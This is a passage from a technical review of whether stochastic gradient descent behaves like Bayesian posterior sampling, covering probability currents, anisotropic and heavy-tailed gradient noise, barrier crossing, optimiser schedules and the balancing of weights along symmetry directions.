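Yokoi and Sato (2019), in *Bayesian Interpretation of SGD as Itô Process*, tried to keep the Gibbs form for many weights with unequal noise. They assumed that the noise on each weight has a constant mean and variance, and proved that SGD then approximates a diffusion with these moments to order √η over a fixed time interval. The result holds for smooth losses, including non-quadratic ones, and does not require Gaussian noise. They then derived a "modified Gibbs distribution" that uses the same temperature in every direction, computed from the average of the inverse noise variances.

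With more than one weight, that last formula fails when the noise variances differ. For a quadratic loss with curvature h in two directions and noise variances 1 and 4, the covariance equation gives stationary variances of 0.5T/h and 2T/h, but Yokoi and Sato's formula gives 0.8T/h for both. Their numerical test used a single weight, for which the formula is correct.

### Several weights and a current

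In several dimensions the current is

J = −ρ∇L − (T/2) ∇·(Cρ)

A stationary density only needs ∇·J = 0. Detailed balance is the stronger condition that J itself is zero everywhere. Near a quadratic minimum with constant C, the density is Gaussian with covariance Σ, and the current becomes

J = ρ (−H + (T/2) CΣ⁻¹) w

The probability current vanishes everywhere only if Σ = (T/2)H⁻¹C. Since the covariance matrix Σ is symmetric, H⁻¹C must be symmetric too, which means HC = CH. Conversely, if H and C commute, this Σ solves the covariance equation HΣ + ΣH = TC. Detailed balance therefore holds exactly when H and C commute, that is, when they share a basis of eigenvectors.

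A well-specified model, with C = H, meets this condition. Its round cloud of weights has the wrong shape, but nothing circulates in it.

For a case that violates the condition, take H = diag(1, 3) and let C have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. The covariance equation gives variances of T/2 and T/6 and a covariance of T/8. The variances are in the ratio 3 to 1, as in a tempered posterior, but the posterior has no correlation between the two weights and SGD has one of 0.43. Substituting Σ into the current gives the average velocity J/ρ at each point:

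- in the w₁ direction, (−3w₁ + 12w₂)/13
- in the w₂ direction, (−4w₁ + 3w₂)/13

The average motion has a rightward component on the positive w₂ axis and a downward component on the positive w₁ axis. The flow runs clockwise along the ellipses of constant density. One turn takes 2π√(13/3) ≈ 13.1 units of time, or about 1,300 steps at η = 0.01. This period does not depend on T.

The circulation shows up only in averages over many turns, not as a visible loop in a single run. The weights' correlation with their earlier position decays in about one unit of time in the flat direction and a third of a unit in the steep one, long before the average flow has carried them around the loop.

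A sampler can have a current and still have the correct stationary density. Chaudhari and Soatto point out that some Monte Carlo methods deliberately add a circulating force because it speeds up convergence without changing the density. But for plain SGD near a quadratic minimum with constant C, any current implies a wrong density. The correct density requires C to be a multiple of the identity, which commutes with every H and so produces no current.

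### The implicit potential

Chaudhari and Soatto wanted a description that holds away from quadratic minima as well. They started from the stationary density, whatever it may be, and defined a potential from it:

Φ(w) = −(T/2) log ρ(w)

By this definition, ρ is a Gibbs density for Φ at temperature T/2. It minimises the average of Φ, minus T/2 times the entropy, and in this sense SGD "performs variational inference", as their title has it. Any positive density minimises a functional of this form for its own potential, so the importance of the result depends on how Φ relates to the loss.

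To find out, they split the force on the weights:

−∇L = −C∇Φ + (T/2) ∇·C + j

The first two terms on the right would by themselves keep ρ stationary without any current. The remainder j is the average velocity J/ρ, so it is zero exactly when detailed balance holds. Stationarity requires ∇·(jρ) = 0. Chaudhari and Soatto also assume that ∇·j = 0, and the two conditions together imply that j is perpendicular to ∇Φ. The flow then follows surfaces of constant density, as in the example with two weights.

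They justify the extra assumption by the second law of thermodynamics, since the assumption makes the KL divergence from the current density to the stationary one fall steadily. But that divergence never rises under any Markov process with a stationary distribution, so their theorem about it does not need the assumption, although their claims about loops do.

Their central lemma is that Φ equals the loss if and only if the noise is isotropic. One direction is the earlier result that isotropic noise cI gives the density exp(−2L/(cT)), so that Φ = L/c, the loss up to a constant factor. For the converse, suppose that Φ = L and that C is constant. Then j = (C − I)∇L, and because j is perpendicular to ∇Φ,

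∇Lᵀ (C − I) ∇L = 0

everywhere. If the gradient points in every direction somewhere in weight space, this forces C = I.

The lemma as stated also covers noise that varies with position, but in that case the converse can fail. With one weight, the one-dimensional formula shows that the noise C(w) = 1 + K exp(2L(w)/T) gives exactly the density exp(−2L/T) for any positive K. This exception is contrived because its noise depends on T, whereas the gradient covariance of SGD does not. With one weight, only constant noise gives the Gibbs form at every temperature, so the lemma's conclusion still holds for practical purposes.

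Another claim does not survive: that Φ depends only on the architecture and the data, never on the learning rate or batch size. This is correct for a quadratic loss with constant noise. In the regression example, however,

Φ(v) = (1/8 + T/2) log(2v² + σ²)

which contains T. Raising the learning rate there changes the potential as well as the temperature.

Chaudhari and Soatto conclude from ∇·j = 0 that the most likely trajectories of SGD follow dw/dt = j and form closed loops. The streamlines of j do close when there are two weights, but with four, a flow around a quadratic minimum can combine two rotations whose periods have no common multiple, in which case it never returns to its starting point. The motion also depends on the pull of the loss and the noise, which act at the same time as j and, in the example above, much faster.

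Their most striking example is a potential with two wells, where the weights settle into a cycle around the saddle point between the wells. They built it by adding a rotating force to a gradient under isotropic noise. The combined force is not the gradient of any loss, so SGD cannot produce these dynamics.

### What they measured in 2017

The measurements are stronger evidence for anisotropy than for loops. Chaudhari and Soatto computed C in full for networks small enough to allow it, including a convolutional network with 13,338 weights on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one with 26,982 weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs). The rank of C was between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the number of weights, and the non-zero eigenvalues spread over a vast range, so the noise was extremely anisotropic.

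They also compared the eigenvalues of C at 20, 40 and 100 per cent of training, found them almost indistinguishable, and inferred that C is close to constant. If so, the noise's dependence on position would have little effect, and the distortion of the stationary distribution would come almost entirely from the noise being stronger in some directions than in others. But matrices with equal eigenvalues can have different eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of C may have changed during training, which matters for whether C commutes with H.

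To look for loops, they trained a network with 16 hidden units on five of the ten MNIST digits, with images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, for 10⁵ epochs (passes through the data). They discarded the first 1,000 epochs and held the learning rate at 10⁻³ after that. They saved the weights once per epoch and took the Fourier transform of the changes from one epoch to the next. Brownian motion would give a flat spectrum, but they found extra power at low frequencies, though no sharp peaks. They also found correlations between weights at very long lags. They read both as signs of the periodic motion that j should cause.

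Both signs can appear without a current. Even in equilibrium, weights that a loss pulls towards a minimum do not perform Brownian motion, and in nearly flat directions they stay correlated for a very long time. Slow, unfinished training would also add power at low frequencies. Training may have been unfinished here, because the norm of the full gradient was still large and fell by a factor of about 3 over the 10⁵ epochs.

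### Measuring the current directly

Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, used a better test. They tracked the signed area that the weights sweep out around the minimum in each plane of weight space, with anticlockwise motion counting as positive. In equilibrium this averages to zero. Near a quadratic minimum with constant noise, the average area per unit of time in the plane of weights i and j is

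½ (HΣ − ΣH)_ij

For the example with H = diag(1, 3) this is −T/8, the minus sign marking clockwise rotation.

They compared this prediction with simulations of 10⁷ to 10⁸ steps on a regression network with seven weights and 200 data points, and on a linear classifier with 490 weights, trained on 60,000 MNIST images of 7 × 7 pixels. In both, the measured covariances and circulations agreed closely with the theory, and the circulation was not zero. This is much stronger evidence for currents than the Fourier spectra, but the models are tiny and each run stayed near a single minimum.

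Adhikari and colleagues also measured entropy production, a quantity from thermodynamics. Here it is the logarithm of how many times more probable a stretch of training is than the same stretch run backwards. In equilibrium the two are equally probable. In the example with two weights, entropy production averages 1/3 per unit of time, whatever T is, so 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 would typically be about 28 times as probable as the same steps in reverse. In theory, the average of exp(−entropy production) is exactly 1, and the simulations came within 0.02 per cent of that for the regression network and 2 per cent for the classifier.

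Physical systems such as a folding protein have no stationary currents, because the same collisions with the surrounding molecules cause both the friction and the random kicks. This makes the matrix that turns force into motion proportional to the diffusion matrix. In plain SGD, the first matrix is the identity and the second is C. The full preconditioner of Mandt and colleagues, proportional to C⁻¹, restores the proportionality near a minimum.

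A stationary distribution without currents can still have the wrong density. Adhikari and colleagues show this with their "earthquake model", which evaluates the full gradient at a randomly displaced point instead of using minibatches. Near a minimum, a displacement of size ζ gives each step noise of covariance η²ζ²H². This covariance commutes with H, so there are no currents, but the stationary covariance is (ηζ²/2)H. The weights therefore vary most in the steepest directions, where a posterior would vary least.

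### Shuffling the data

All of this assumes that SGD draws each batch independently. Many training programs instead shuffle the data and go through all of it before repeating any example. At fixed weights, the gradient errors of the batches in one epoch add up to zero. The error that remains at the end of the epoch comes from the order of the batches, because an early error moves the weights and so changes the later gradients.

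Adhikari and colleagues treat a whole epoch as one step. Let N = n/S be the number of batches per epoch. Over an epoch, independent batches contribute noise of covariance Nη²C/S. For shuffled batches, their approximation, in the present notation, is

(η⁴N³/(12S)) HCH

If H and C commute, shuffling therefore multiplies the noise variance in a direction of curvature h by about (ηNh)²/12, which is 1/1,200 at ηNh = 0.1. In both of their models, shuffling reduced the stationary covariances by roughly four orders of magnitude. It also moved the centre of the distribution away from the minimum of the loss by an amount of order η, but the shuffled runs still ended closer to the minimum on average because they fluctuated much less.

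These figures describe the weights at the end of each epoch. Halfway through an epoch, the errors have not yet cancelled, so the weights stray further.

For the Bayesian reading, shuffling is worse than a mere change of temperature. With isotropic noise cI, independent batches lead to the stationary covariance (cT/2)H⁻¹, which has the posterior's shape. Under shuffling, the epoch-to-epoch covariance becomes

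(cn²T³/24) H

so even perfectly isotropic noise makes the weights vary most in the steepest directions, as in the earthquake model. The dependence on T is also cubic instead of linear.

The approximation requires ηNh to be small. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and η = 0.1, ηN is 50, so the approximation holds only in directions where the curvature h is well below 0.02.

The same group looked for ways to turn SGD back into an equilibrium process. In a conference talk, *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, Hinczewski, Adhikari and colleagues proposed running a "thermalized" SGD after ordinary training has converged, to estimate the posterior distribution of a network's predictions. The paper of the same title develops a specific algorithm, SGWORLD, which combines shuffled batches with SGLD. At the end of each epoch, it adds isotropic noise and a correction for the shifted centre.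 The remaining minibatch noise is so small that the injected noise dominates at much larger learning rates than in SGLD.

They calculated that, for a linear regression with three weights and a known posterior, the KL divergence from the posterior falls as η⁶ for SGWORLD and as η² for SGLD. Without the correction, SGWORLD was only marginally better than SGLD. The correction requires the gradient of an expression that already contains gradients, and there is still no efficient way to estimate it in large networks.

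### A Gibbs law for groups of critical points

The results so far describe either a single weight or the neighbourhood of one minimum. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, compare whole regions of a non-convex loss, and they work with the discrete algorithm instead of the diffusion. They assume that the points of zero gradient form finitely many connected groups, such as isolated minima, saddle points or curves of minima. In the long run, they prove, SGD spends a fraction of its time near group i that is proportional to

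exp(−E_i/η)

up to an error in E_i that can be made as small as one likes by taking η small enough. This has the form of a Gibbs distribution with temperature η, in which each group has an energy E_i.

The energies come from the theory of large deviations, which estimates the probabilities of rare events. Every path through weight space has a cost, and SGD follows a path of cost A with probability of about exp(−A/η). For Gaussian noise, the cost is

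(S/2) ∫ (ẇ + ∇L)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ẇ + ∇L) dt

where ẇ is the velocity along the path. Going downhill with the gradient is free, and any other motion needs help from the noise. The cost of moving from one group to another is that of the cheapest path between them. To get E_i, one links all the other groups to group i by a tree of such moves and takes the smallest possible total cost.

With two minima and one saddle point between them, the energy of each minimum is the effective barrier to leaving the other. In the example of two equal wells with noise of 2 and 1, the effective barriers to leaving them, divided by η, are 5 and 10. The law therefore favours the well with less noise by a factor of e⁵, which agrees with the exact one-dimensional formula.

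If the noise is Gaussian and isotropic with constant variance c, the most likely path up a slope is the downhill path in reverse. The action of this path, which measures how unlikely it is, equals 2S/c times the rise in loss. The energies are then 2SL_i/c plus a constant, so exp(−E_i/η) is proportional to the familiar Gibbs weight exp(−2L_i/(cT)). With any other noise, the group with the lowest energy need not contain the global minimum of the loss. If the noise is not Gaussian, the action depends on the noise's whole distribution and not only on its covariance C, so the diffusion equation can also give the wrong rate at which SGD crosses a barrier.

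Azizian and colleagues consider gradient noise whose variance grows in proportion to the loss, as Mori and colleagues found in experiments. That finding conflicts with the nearly constant spectra of 2017. If the finding is right, the difficulty of leaving a minimum depends on differences in the logarithm of the loss, and minima with a loss close to zero become extremely hard to leave. With one weight and C = aL, the stationary density is L^(−1−2/(aT)), which is a power of the loss, whereas the posterior is exponential in the loss.

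The law restores part of the Bayesian picture. SGD's long-run distribution is exponentially concentrated near critical points, and for every group of saddle points or maxima there is a group of minima that SGD visits exponentially more often. A tempered posterior at low temperature behaves the same way. But the proof requires the noise to have full rank at every point. This condition fails for any network with more weights than training examples, and for the networks in which Chaudhari and Soatto found that the noise had 2 per cent of full rank or less.

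Even where the theorem applies, it is too coarse to detect the effects that singular learning theory studies. In the earlier example of minima w² and w⁴ with equal loss, if the noise is isotropic with c = 1, the exact Gibbs density at T = 0.01 puts about 3.8 times as much mass near the quartic minimum as near the quadratic one. This ratio grows as T^(−1/4) when T falls. But because the two minima have equal energy, the theorem implies only that η times the logarithm of the ratio goes to zero, which would also be true if the ratio were 1. The theorem also gives only one total for each connected group, not how the weights' time is distributed along a curve of minima. It supplies a counterpart to the first term of the Bayesian free energy nL_n(w0) + λ log n, with the energy in place of the loss and 1/η in place of n, but its margin of error is larger than any counterpart to λ log n.

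## Do real training runs behave like this diffusion, and do they settle?

In real networks, the gradient noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves more sharply, roughly as the model with C proportional to H assumes. But training runs end long before the weights can settle along the flattest directions or cross high barriers between minima.

### How closely the noise follows the curvature

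The usual argument that C is proportional to H assumes a well-specified model, for which both matrices equal the Fisher information. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that a classifier trained on fixed labels cannot meet this assumption. Each training image has one label, so the model would have to give that label probability 1, which a softmax output reaches only with infinite weights. There also can't be a universal constant linking C to H, because multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 and C by 100. The factor may instead depend on the loss. In linear regression with residual variance σ², for example, C is close to σ²H, and σ² is proportional to the loss.

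Their own explanation starts from two similar examples of the same class. Swapping one for the other slightly changes a layer's input, and a small change in the layer's weights could have had the same effect on its output. The two examples' gradients therefore differ by roughly that weight change times the Hessian h_p of a single example's loss. If the weight changes have no preferred direction, C is proportional to the average of h_p², whereas H is the average of h_p. If no h_p has negative eigenvalues, the noise variance C_ii along the i-th eigenvector of H lies between a multiple of h_i² and a multiple of h_i, where h_i is the curvature along that eigenvector. A power law C_ii ∝ h_i^γ that holds down to very small curvatures must then have γ between 1 and 2.

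They measured the exponent γ in single fully connected layers of trained networks, over the 1,000 directions of highest curvature, and the power law fitted very well. γ was close to 1 with squared error and reached about 1.4 with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It also changed with the layer, the learning rate and the batch size, and several layers taken together need not follow any single power law. Theory for simpler models gives an exponent of 1. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in its model, the noise variance in any direction is proportional to the curvature up to constants.

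An exponent γ above 1 takes SGD further from the posterior than the γ = 1 of a well-specified model, which gives the weights equal variance in every direction. Near a quadratic minimum, the variance of the weights is TC_ii/(2h_i), which grows as h_i^(γ−1). With γ = 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 6.3 times the variance, while the posterior variance there is 100 times smaller.

It is harder to say whether C and H commute, which determines whether probability circulates. Zhang, Yang and Tu conclude that they approximately do, but by the standard measure, the real C can be further from commuting with H than a randomly rotated C. They attribute this to the measure's weighting, which multiplies each off-diagonal entry of C by a difference in curvature, and instead use the correlation between the noise along pairs of Hessian eigenvectors. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10,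 the average magnitude of this correlation was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after random rotation.

For currents, though, differences in curvature do matter. The covariance equation gives the area swept out per unit of time in the plane of eigenvectors i and j as

(T/2) C_ij (h_i − h_j)/(h_i + h_j)

which is largest, for a given C_ij, when the two curvatures are very different. In the earlier example with H = diag(1, 3), the noise correlation was 0.5. With a correlation of 0.066 the same pair would circulate about an eighth as strongly. Currents in a typical plane are therefore probably weak, but a large network has a great many planes.

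### Is the noise heavy-tailed?

The diffusion also assumes Gaussian noise. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban (2019) argued that the variance of gradient noise may be infinite. Sums of such noise converge to an α-stable distribution, whose density falls off only as |x|^(−α−1) with α below 2. The weights would then make occasional long jumps, the time to leave a minimum would depend on the width of its basin instead of the height of the barrier, and the resulting distribution would look nothing like a Gibbs distribution.

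Fits to real gradients seem to support this. Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, trained a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and found α = 1.09 in the first 1,000 steps and 1.58 in the last 1,000 of 24,000. But a fit that pools many weights and steps cannot show that the noise on any one weight has infinite variance, because a mixture of Gaussians with different variances also has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

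Gradient noise from a fixed training set cannot have infinite variance, because at given weights there are only n gradients to draw from. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, extend this result to data drawn from any distribution with finite fourth moments, for the common activation functions and losses. They attribute the apparent heavy tails to small batches. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the distance between the distribution of a batch average and a Gaussian is at most a constant times √(kurtosis/S), where S is the batch size and the kurtosis is the average fourth power of the noise after scaling it to unit variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If the kurtosis is 1,000, the batch must contain 100,000 examples to bring the bound down to a tenth of the constant.

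Language models are an extreme case because most words are rare. The input weights that represent a token (a word or part of a word) receive a gradient only when that token occurs. If the token makes up a fraction p of the text, the kurtosis of this gradient is at least of order 1/p. If tokens are drawn independently, a batch of a million has a 37 per cent chance of containing no copies of a one-in-a-million token. The noise on that token's weights is therefore far from Gaussian, although its variance is finite.

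This harms the diffusion approximation less than one might expect, because the weights average the noise over about 1/(ηh) steps in a direction of curvature h. If the learning rate η is small and the noise has finite variance, the central limit theorem makes the total noise over those steps approximately Gaussian, even with batches of one example. This argument doesn't cover barrier crossings, which depend on rare sequences of large kicks.

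The weights themselves can have heavy tails even under Gaussian noise, if the noise grows with distance from the minimum. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, measured the trace of the noise covariance around minima of a plain convolutional network and a ResNet-18. A quadratic curve fitted it well, with its lowest point close to the minimum. For one weight with C(w) = a + bw² and curvature h, the one-dimensional formula of the previous section gives

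ρ(w) ∝ (a + bw²)^(−1−h/(Tb))

The tails follow a power law, as in the earlier regression example, so heavy-tailed weights are not evidence that the noise has infinite variance. Meng and colleagues' formula lacks the −1 in the exponent because their Fokker–Planck equation does not use the Itô interpretation, which is the one that matches SGD.

Finite variance alone does not guarantee a Gibbs distribution. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives uneven, position-dependent noise as a reason to doubt that the distribution is Gibbs.

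### When the step size matters

The exact error of the diffusion, given earlier for one weight, extends to many. For a quadratic loss with constant C, the stationary covariance of the discrete algorithm satisfies

HΣ + ΣH = TC + ηHΣH

The last term is missing from the diffusion. HΣH is the covariance of the full gradient in the stationary state, so the diffusion is accurate when the full gradient is small compared with the minibatch noise. In a single direction, the true variance equals the diffusion's multiplied by

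1 + (mean square of the full gradient)/(variance of the minibatch noise)

Anyone can estimate this ratio during training. It rises when engineers who use more processors raise η and S together, as they often do.

Li, Malladi and Arora tested the approximation on whole networks in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (2021). Their algorithm takes many more, much smaller steps than SGD and amplifies the noise to compensate, so that it approaches the diffusion while T and C stay the same. They found that the diffusion can capture how common networks train and generalise, and they derived a necessary condition for it to do so. But two algorithms can reach similar accuracy with different distributions of weights.

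### Weights that keep moving

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, took five networks already trained on ImageNet and continued training them for ten epochs at the final learning rate. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the starting point kept growing, roughly as k^c after k steps. For a random walk c is 1, and for steady motion in a straight line it is 2. In a ResNet-18, c depended on the learning rate, batch size and momentum, and was lower at larger learning rates.

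They attribute this to correlation between successive steps. Momentum keeps the weights moving in flat directions, which raises c. It also makes them oscillate in steep directions, so later steps partly undo earlier ones. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, with 0.9 of each step carried over to the next, oscillation begins at a curvature of about 26. A larger learning rate lowers this threshold, so more directions oscillate and the weights drift apart more slowly.

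The weights can keep moving even when their distribution is stationary. In a stationary state with covariance Σ, the average squared distance between the weights at two times levels off at 2 Tr Σ as the times get further apart. If the growth in this distance continued forever, no stationary state with finite variance could exist, but ten epochs are too few to tell whether it does. Where the training loss is completely flat, only weight decay pulls the weights back, and for the ResNet-18 this takes about 10⁷ steps, or 2,000 epochs.

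The fitted c increased with the length of the trajectory, which suggests that these networks were still some way from settling. Near a plateau, the fitted c should fall, whereas a slow, steady drift added to random motion would make it rise.

Chen and colleagues followed training from the start, using SGD without momentum. Early on, the exponent was above 1 except at short time lags. After about 21,000 steps it was 0.78, meaning the weights spread more slowly than in a random walk, and it was still below 1 in a run of 5,000 epochs. They attribute the fast phase to long jumps in a loss landscape with fractal-like regions. Ordinary descent can also produce fast diffusion. At their smallest learning rate, 0.001, the early exponent was 2, the value for weights moving steadily in one direction.

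The slow phase doesn't require unusual noise either. (Another account, the porous-medium model, belongs with degenerate minima.) Near a quadratic minimum with C = σ²H, the average squared displacement over k steps is

Tσ² Σ_i (1 − exp(−ηh_i k))

where the sum runs over the directions. Each direction contributes a growing amount until k reaches about 1/(ηh_i), and then stops. If the number of directions per unit of curvature falls as h^(−1.78) over a wide range, the total grows as k^0.78 over the corresponding range of times. On this reading, slow diffusion means that the steep directions have settled and the flat ones have not.

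Kunin and colleagues also tested the shape of the fluctuations. Assuming C = σ²H, they derived a "modified loss" whose Gibbs distribution is the stationary distribution. Without weight decay, this modified loss has the same curvature in every direction in which the original loss is curved, so the fluctuations should form the round cloud of the well-specified model. They projected five epochs of the ResNet-18's path onto the first and thirtieth Hessian eigenvectors, whose curvatures differ by a factor of about 6. The path spread equally in both directions, whereas with isotropic noise it would have spread about 2.4 times as widely in the flatter direction.

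This is direct evidence from a large network against a Gibbs distribution on the training loss, though it comes from visual inspection of two directions. It also can't determine γ, because with γ = 1.4 the path would be only 1.4 times as wide in the steeper direction, which is easy to miss in a short, correlated path.

Another prediction matched the data closely. If 1 − μ is the fraction of each step that momentum carries over, the mean squared step should be

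η² Tr C/(S(1 − (1−μ)²))

An estimate of Tr C from one run accurately predicted the step size for a range of learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. The noise level was therefore almost constant in the region the runs explored. But a random walk that never settles would also pass this test.

They also plotted position against velocity, saw the weights rotate, and interpreted this as broken detailed balance. But a pendulum in thermal equilibrium with the surrounding air rotates in the same way, because a positive velocity always increases the position. These rotations therefore differ from the circulation between weights that Adhikari and colleagues measured.

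### Crossing barriers

Moving between minima can take far longer than settling around one of them. Suppose the noise is isotropic with constant variance c and a barrier of height ΔL separates two wells. The Gibbs density at the top of the barrier is exp(−2ΔL/(cT)) times the density at the bottom of the well. The weights therefore spend only a tiny fraction of their time near the top, and the average wait for a crossing is roughly the inverse of that fraction. To climb, the weights need a long series of kicks that happen to point uphill against the gradient, and the probabilities of the kicks multiply. In one dimension the time to reach the top is about

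(2π/√(h_a|h_b|)) exp(2ΔL/(cT))

where h_a is the curvature at the minimum and h_b the curvature at the top. With both curvatures of size 1, c = 1, η = 0.1 and S = 100, a barrier of 0.005 takes about 1.4 million steps. A barrier of 0.01 takes about 30 billion.

Noise that grows away from the minimum makes crossings much faster. For C(w) = a + bw², Meng and colleagues replace the exponential by

(1 + 2bΔL/(ha))^(κ − 1/2), with κ = h/(Tb)

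If 2ΔL/(aT) = 20 and κ = 5, this factor is about 1,400, compared with about 5 × 10⁸ for constant noise. For a fixed κ, the escape time is polynomial in the barrier height, as they describe it. But κ is proportional to 1/T, so the escape time still grows exponentially as the noise temperature falls. Halving T in this example raises the factor from 1,400 to 4.4 million.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues followed their work on the long-run distribution with *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (2025). They prove matching upper and lower bounds on the time SGD needs to reach a global minimum. These bounds depend mainly on the hardest obstacles on the way from the starting point, and the difficulty of an obstacle depends on both the loss and the noise. When the learning rate η is small, the time is exponential in this difficulty divided by η. Shallow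 obstacles can still be easy to cross, so some networks may train quickly, but the result gives no reason to expect an ordinary run to divide its time between deep minima in the stationary proportions.

### Schedules, Adam and single-pass training

Most practical runs have no constant temperature. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from η₀ to zero over the last K steps. Near a quadratic minimum, each direction keeps adjusting to the falling temperature until the remaining training time, measured in the diffusion's units, is about 1/h_i. Its variance then more or less freezes. For directions steep enough to forget the state before the decay, solving the variance equation gives a final variance proportional to

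C_ii h_i^(−3/2) K^(−1/2)

If C = σ²H, the final variance falls with curvature as h_i^(−1/2), so a direction with 100 times the curvature ends up with a tenth of the variance. The two variances would be equal at a constant learning rate and would differ by a factor of 100 in a posterior. Decaying the learning rate therefore brings the distribution of endpoints within one basin closer to the posterior's shape, but no single value of β fits every direction.

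Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients. Near a minimum the noise dominates these gradients, so the divisor is about √(C_ii/S). If H and C are diagonal in the original weights, the stationary variance is then about

η√C_ii/(2h_i√S)

The noise temperature is η/√S instead of η/S. With C = σ²H, the variance again falls as h_i^(−1/2), which is halfway between the SGD and posterior variances on a logarithmic scale. The diagonal preconditioner of Mandt and colleagues would divide by C_ii itself. In real networks, the Hessian's eigenvectors are generally not aligned with individual weights, and the match is worse.

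Adam can still agree with Bayesian theory on coarser questions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer attention network that learns to copy the preceding token. The paper's theory predicts that the network's posterior switches abruptly to copying once there are enough training examples, about 300 in this set-up, and experiments with both Bayesian sampling and standard Adam training confirmed the transition. Where the switch occurs depends on which solution prevails, and two methods can agree on that even when their weights fluctuate quite differently.

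Language models usually train on most of their text only once. Each batch is then a fresh sample, so SGD follows the expected loss on new data instead of the loss on a fixed training set. This removes one of the mismatches with SLT, but it also leaves no fixed posterior to converge to, because the posterior narrows with every new example. With isotropic noise, the rule for matching the posterior is η = 2S/(nc). Since n = Sk at step k, this becomes η = 2/(ck), so the learning rate would have to fall as 1/k to keep matching the posterior.

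Single-pass training also changes where the randomness comes from. Suppose the loss is ½(w − x)², each batch is one example, and the learning rate at step k is η = 1/k. After k steps, w is exactly the average of the examples so far. Runs therefore end at different values of w only if they use different data, whereas the posterior for w given a single dataset still has positive width.

### The order of the limits

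The result of small noise and long training depends on which limit one takes first. If the noise goes to zero first, SGD becomes plain gradient descent, and each run goes to the bottom of the basin it started in and stays there however long training continues. If time goes to infinity first, the weights reach their stationary distribution at a fixed T, and lowering T afterwards concentrates that distribution on the minima with the lowest energy.

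The earlier example of two equally deep wells, with noise of 2 in the left well and 1 in the right, shows the difference. Suppose half of the runs start in each well. If the noise goes to zero first, they all stay where they started, but if time goes to infinity first, the share in the right well approaches 100 per cent as T falls. The time needed to leave the left well is roughly exp(0.05/T), up to a constant factor, which is about 150 units at T = 0.01 and more than 10²¹ at T = 0.001. If both limits are taken together, the outcome depends on T times the logarithm of the training time. Runs stay in their starting wells if this product stays below 0.05.

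Watanabe's theorems start from the posterior, which already assigns relative probabilities to all regions of weight space, and then let the number of training examples n grow. For a sampler, this corresponds to taking the limit of infinite time before the limit of zero noise. A training run whose learning rate decays to zero after a fixed number of steps is closer to the opposite order, in which the initial weights and the early, noisy part of training determine which basin it ends in.

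## What does SGD do along directions where symmetry leaves the loss unchanged?

Along a direction in which the loss is exactly flat, the gradient is zero, so only the noise and any weight decay determine where the weights settle. Many networks have such directions because of their architecture. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. Multiplying the unit's bias and incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Every hidden ReLU unit has this rescaling symmetry, and as c varies, the weights trace out a curve on which the loss is constant.

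### The law of balance

The smallest model with this symmetry has two weights in a row and the loss (uwx − y)² on an example (x, y). Its function depends only on the product v = uw, so the curves of constant loss are hyperbolas. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) proved in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD moves along these curves towards the points where |u| = |w|.

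Let g be the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to v. By the chain rule, the gradient is wg for u and ug for w, so one step replaces u by u − ηwg and w by w − ηug. Squaring both and subtracting gives

u_new² − w_new² = (u² − w²)(1 − η²g²)

Both squares contain the term −2ηuwg, which cancels. What remains depends on g², so noise of either sign shrinks the imbalance u² − w², provided that the step is not very large. Near the minimum, g averages to zero and its mean square is C0/S, where C0 is the variance of the derivative on a single example. Each step therefore removes an average fraction η²C0/S of the imbalance. In the diffusion's units of time, this becomes

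d(u² − w²)/dt = −T C0 (u² − w²)

Ziyin, Li and Ueda call this the law of balance and derive it from the diffusion with Itô's formula. Although u and w both fluctuate, the equation for their imbalance has no random term. With η = 0.1, S = 10 and C0 = 1, each step removes 0.1 per cent of the imbalance, so it falls by a factor of e every 1,000 steps. With η = 0.01 and S = 100, the same reduction takes a million steps.

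Their experiments on this loss compared three algorithms:

- Gradient descent on the full data set conserved the imbalance. In the exact formula, g goes to zero at the minimum, so the imbalance shrinks slightly on the way down and then stops changing.
- Gradient descent with added isotropic noise spread out along the curve without limit. Here u and w receive independent random kicks, so the linear terms no longer cancel and the imbalance performs a random walk with no restoring force.
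- SGD went to |u| = |w|. After 500 steps it had settled, while gradient descent with isotropic noise was still diffusing.

The posterior also spreads out along the curve, but the prior limits how far. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each weight and data that fix v near 1, the posterior density as a function of log(u/w) falls to 1/e of its peak when one weight is about 3.7 times the other. With a prior variance of 100, that ratio is about 200. More data determine v more precisely but do not reduce this spread. In SGD, weight decay takes the place of the prior, but it has a different effect along the curve. A penalty (κ/2)(u² + w²) raises the imbalance's decay rate from TC0 to TC0 + 2κ, so the weights reach the same balanced points sooner.

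### When is the divergence from the posterior infinite?

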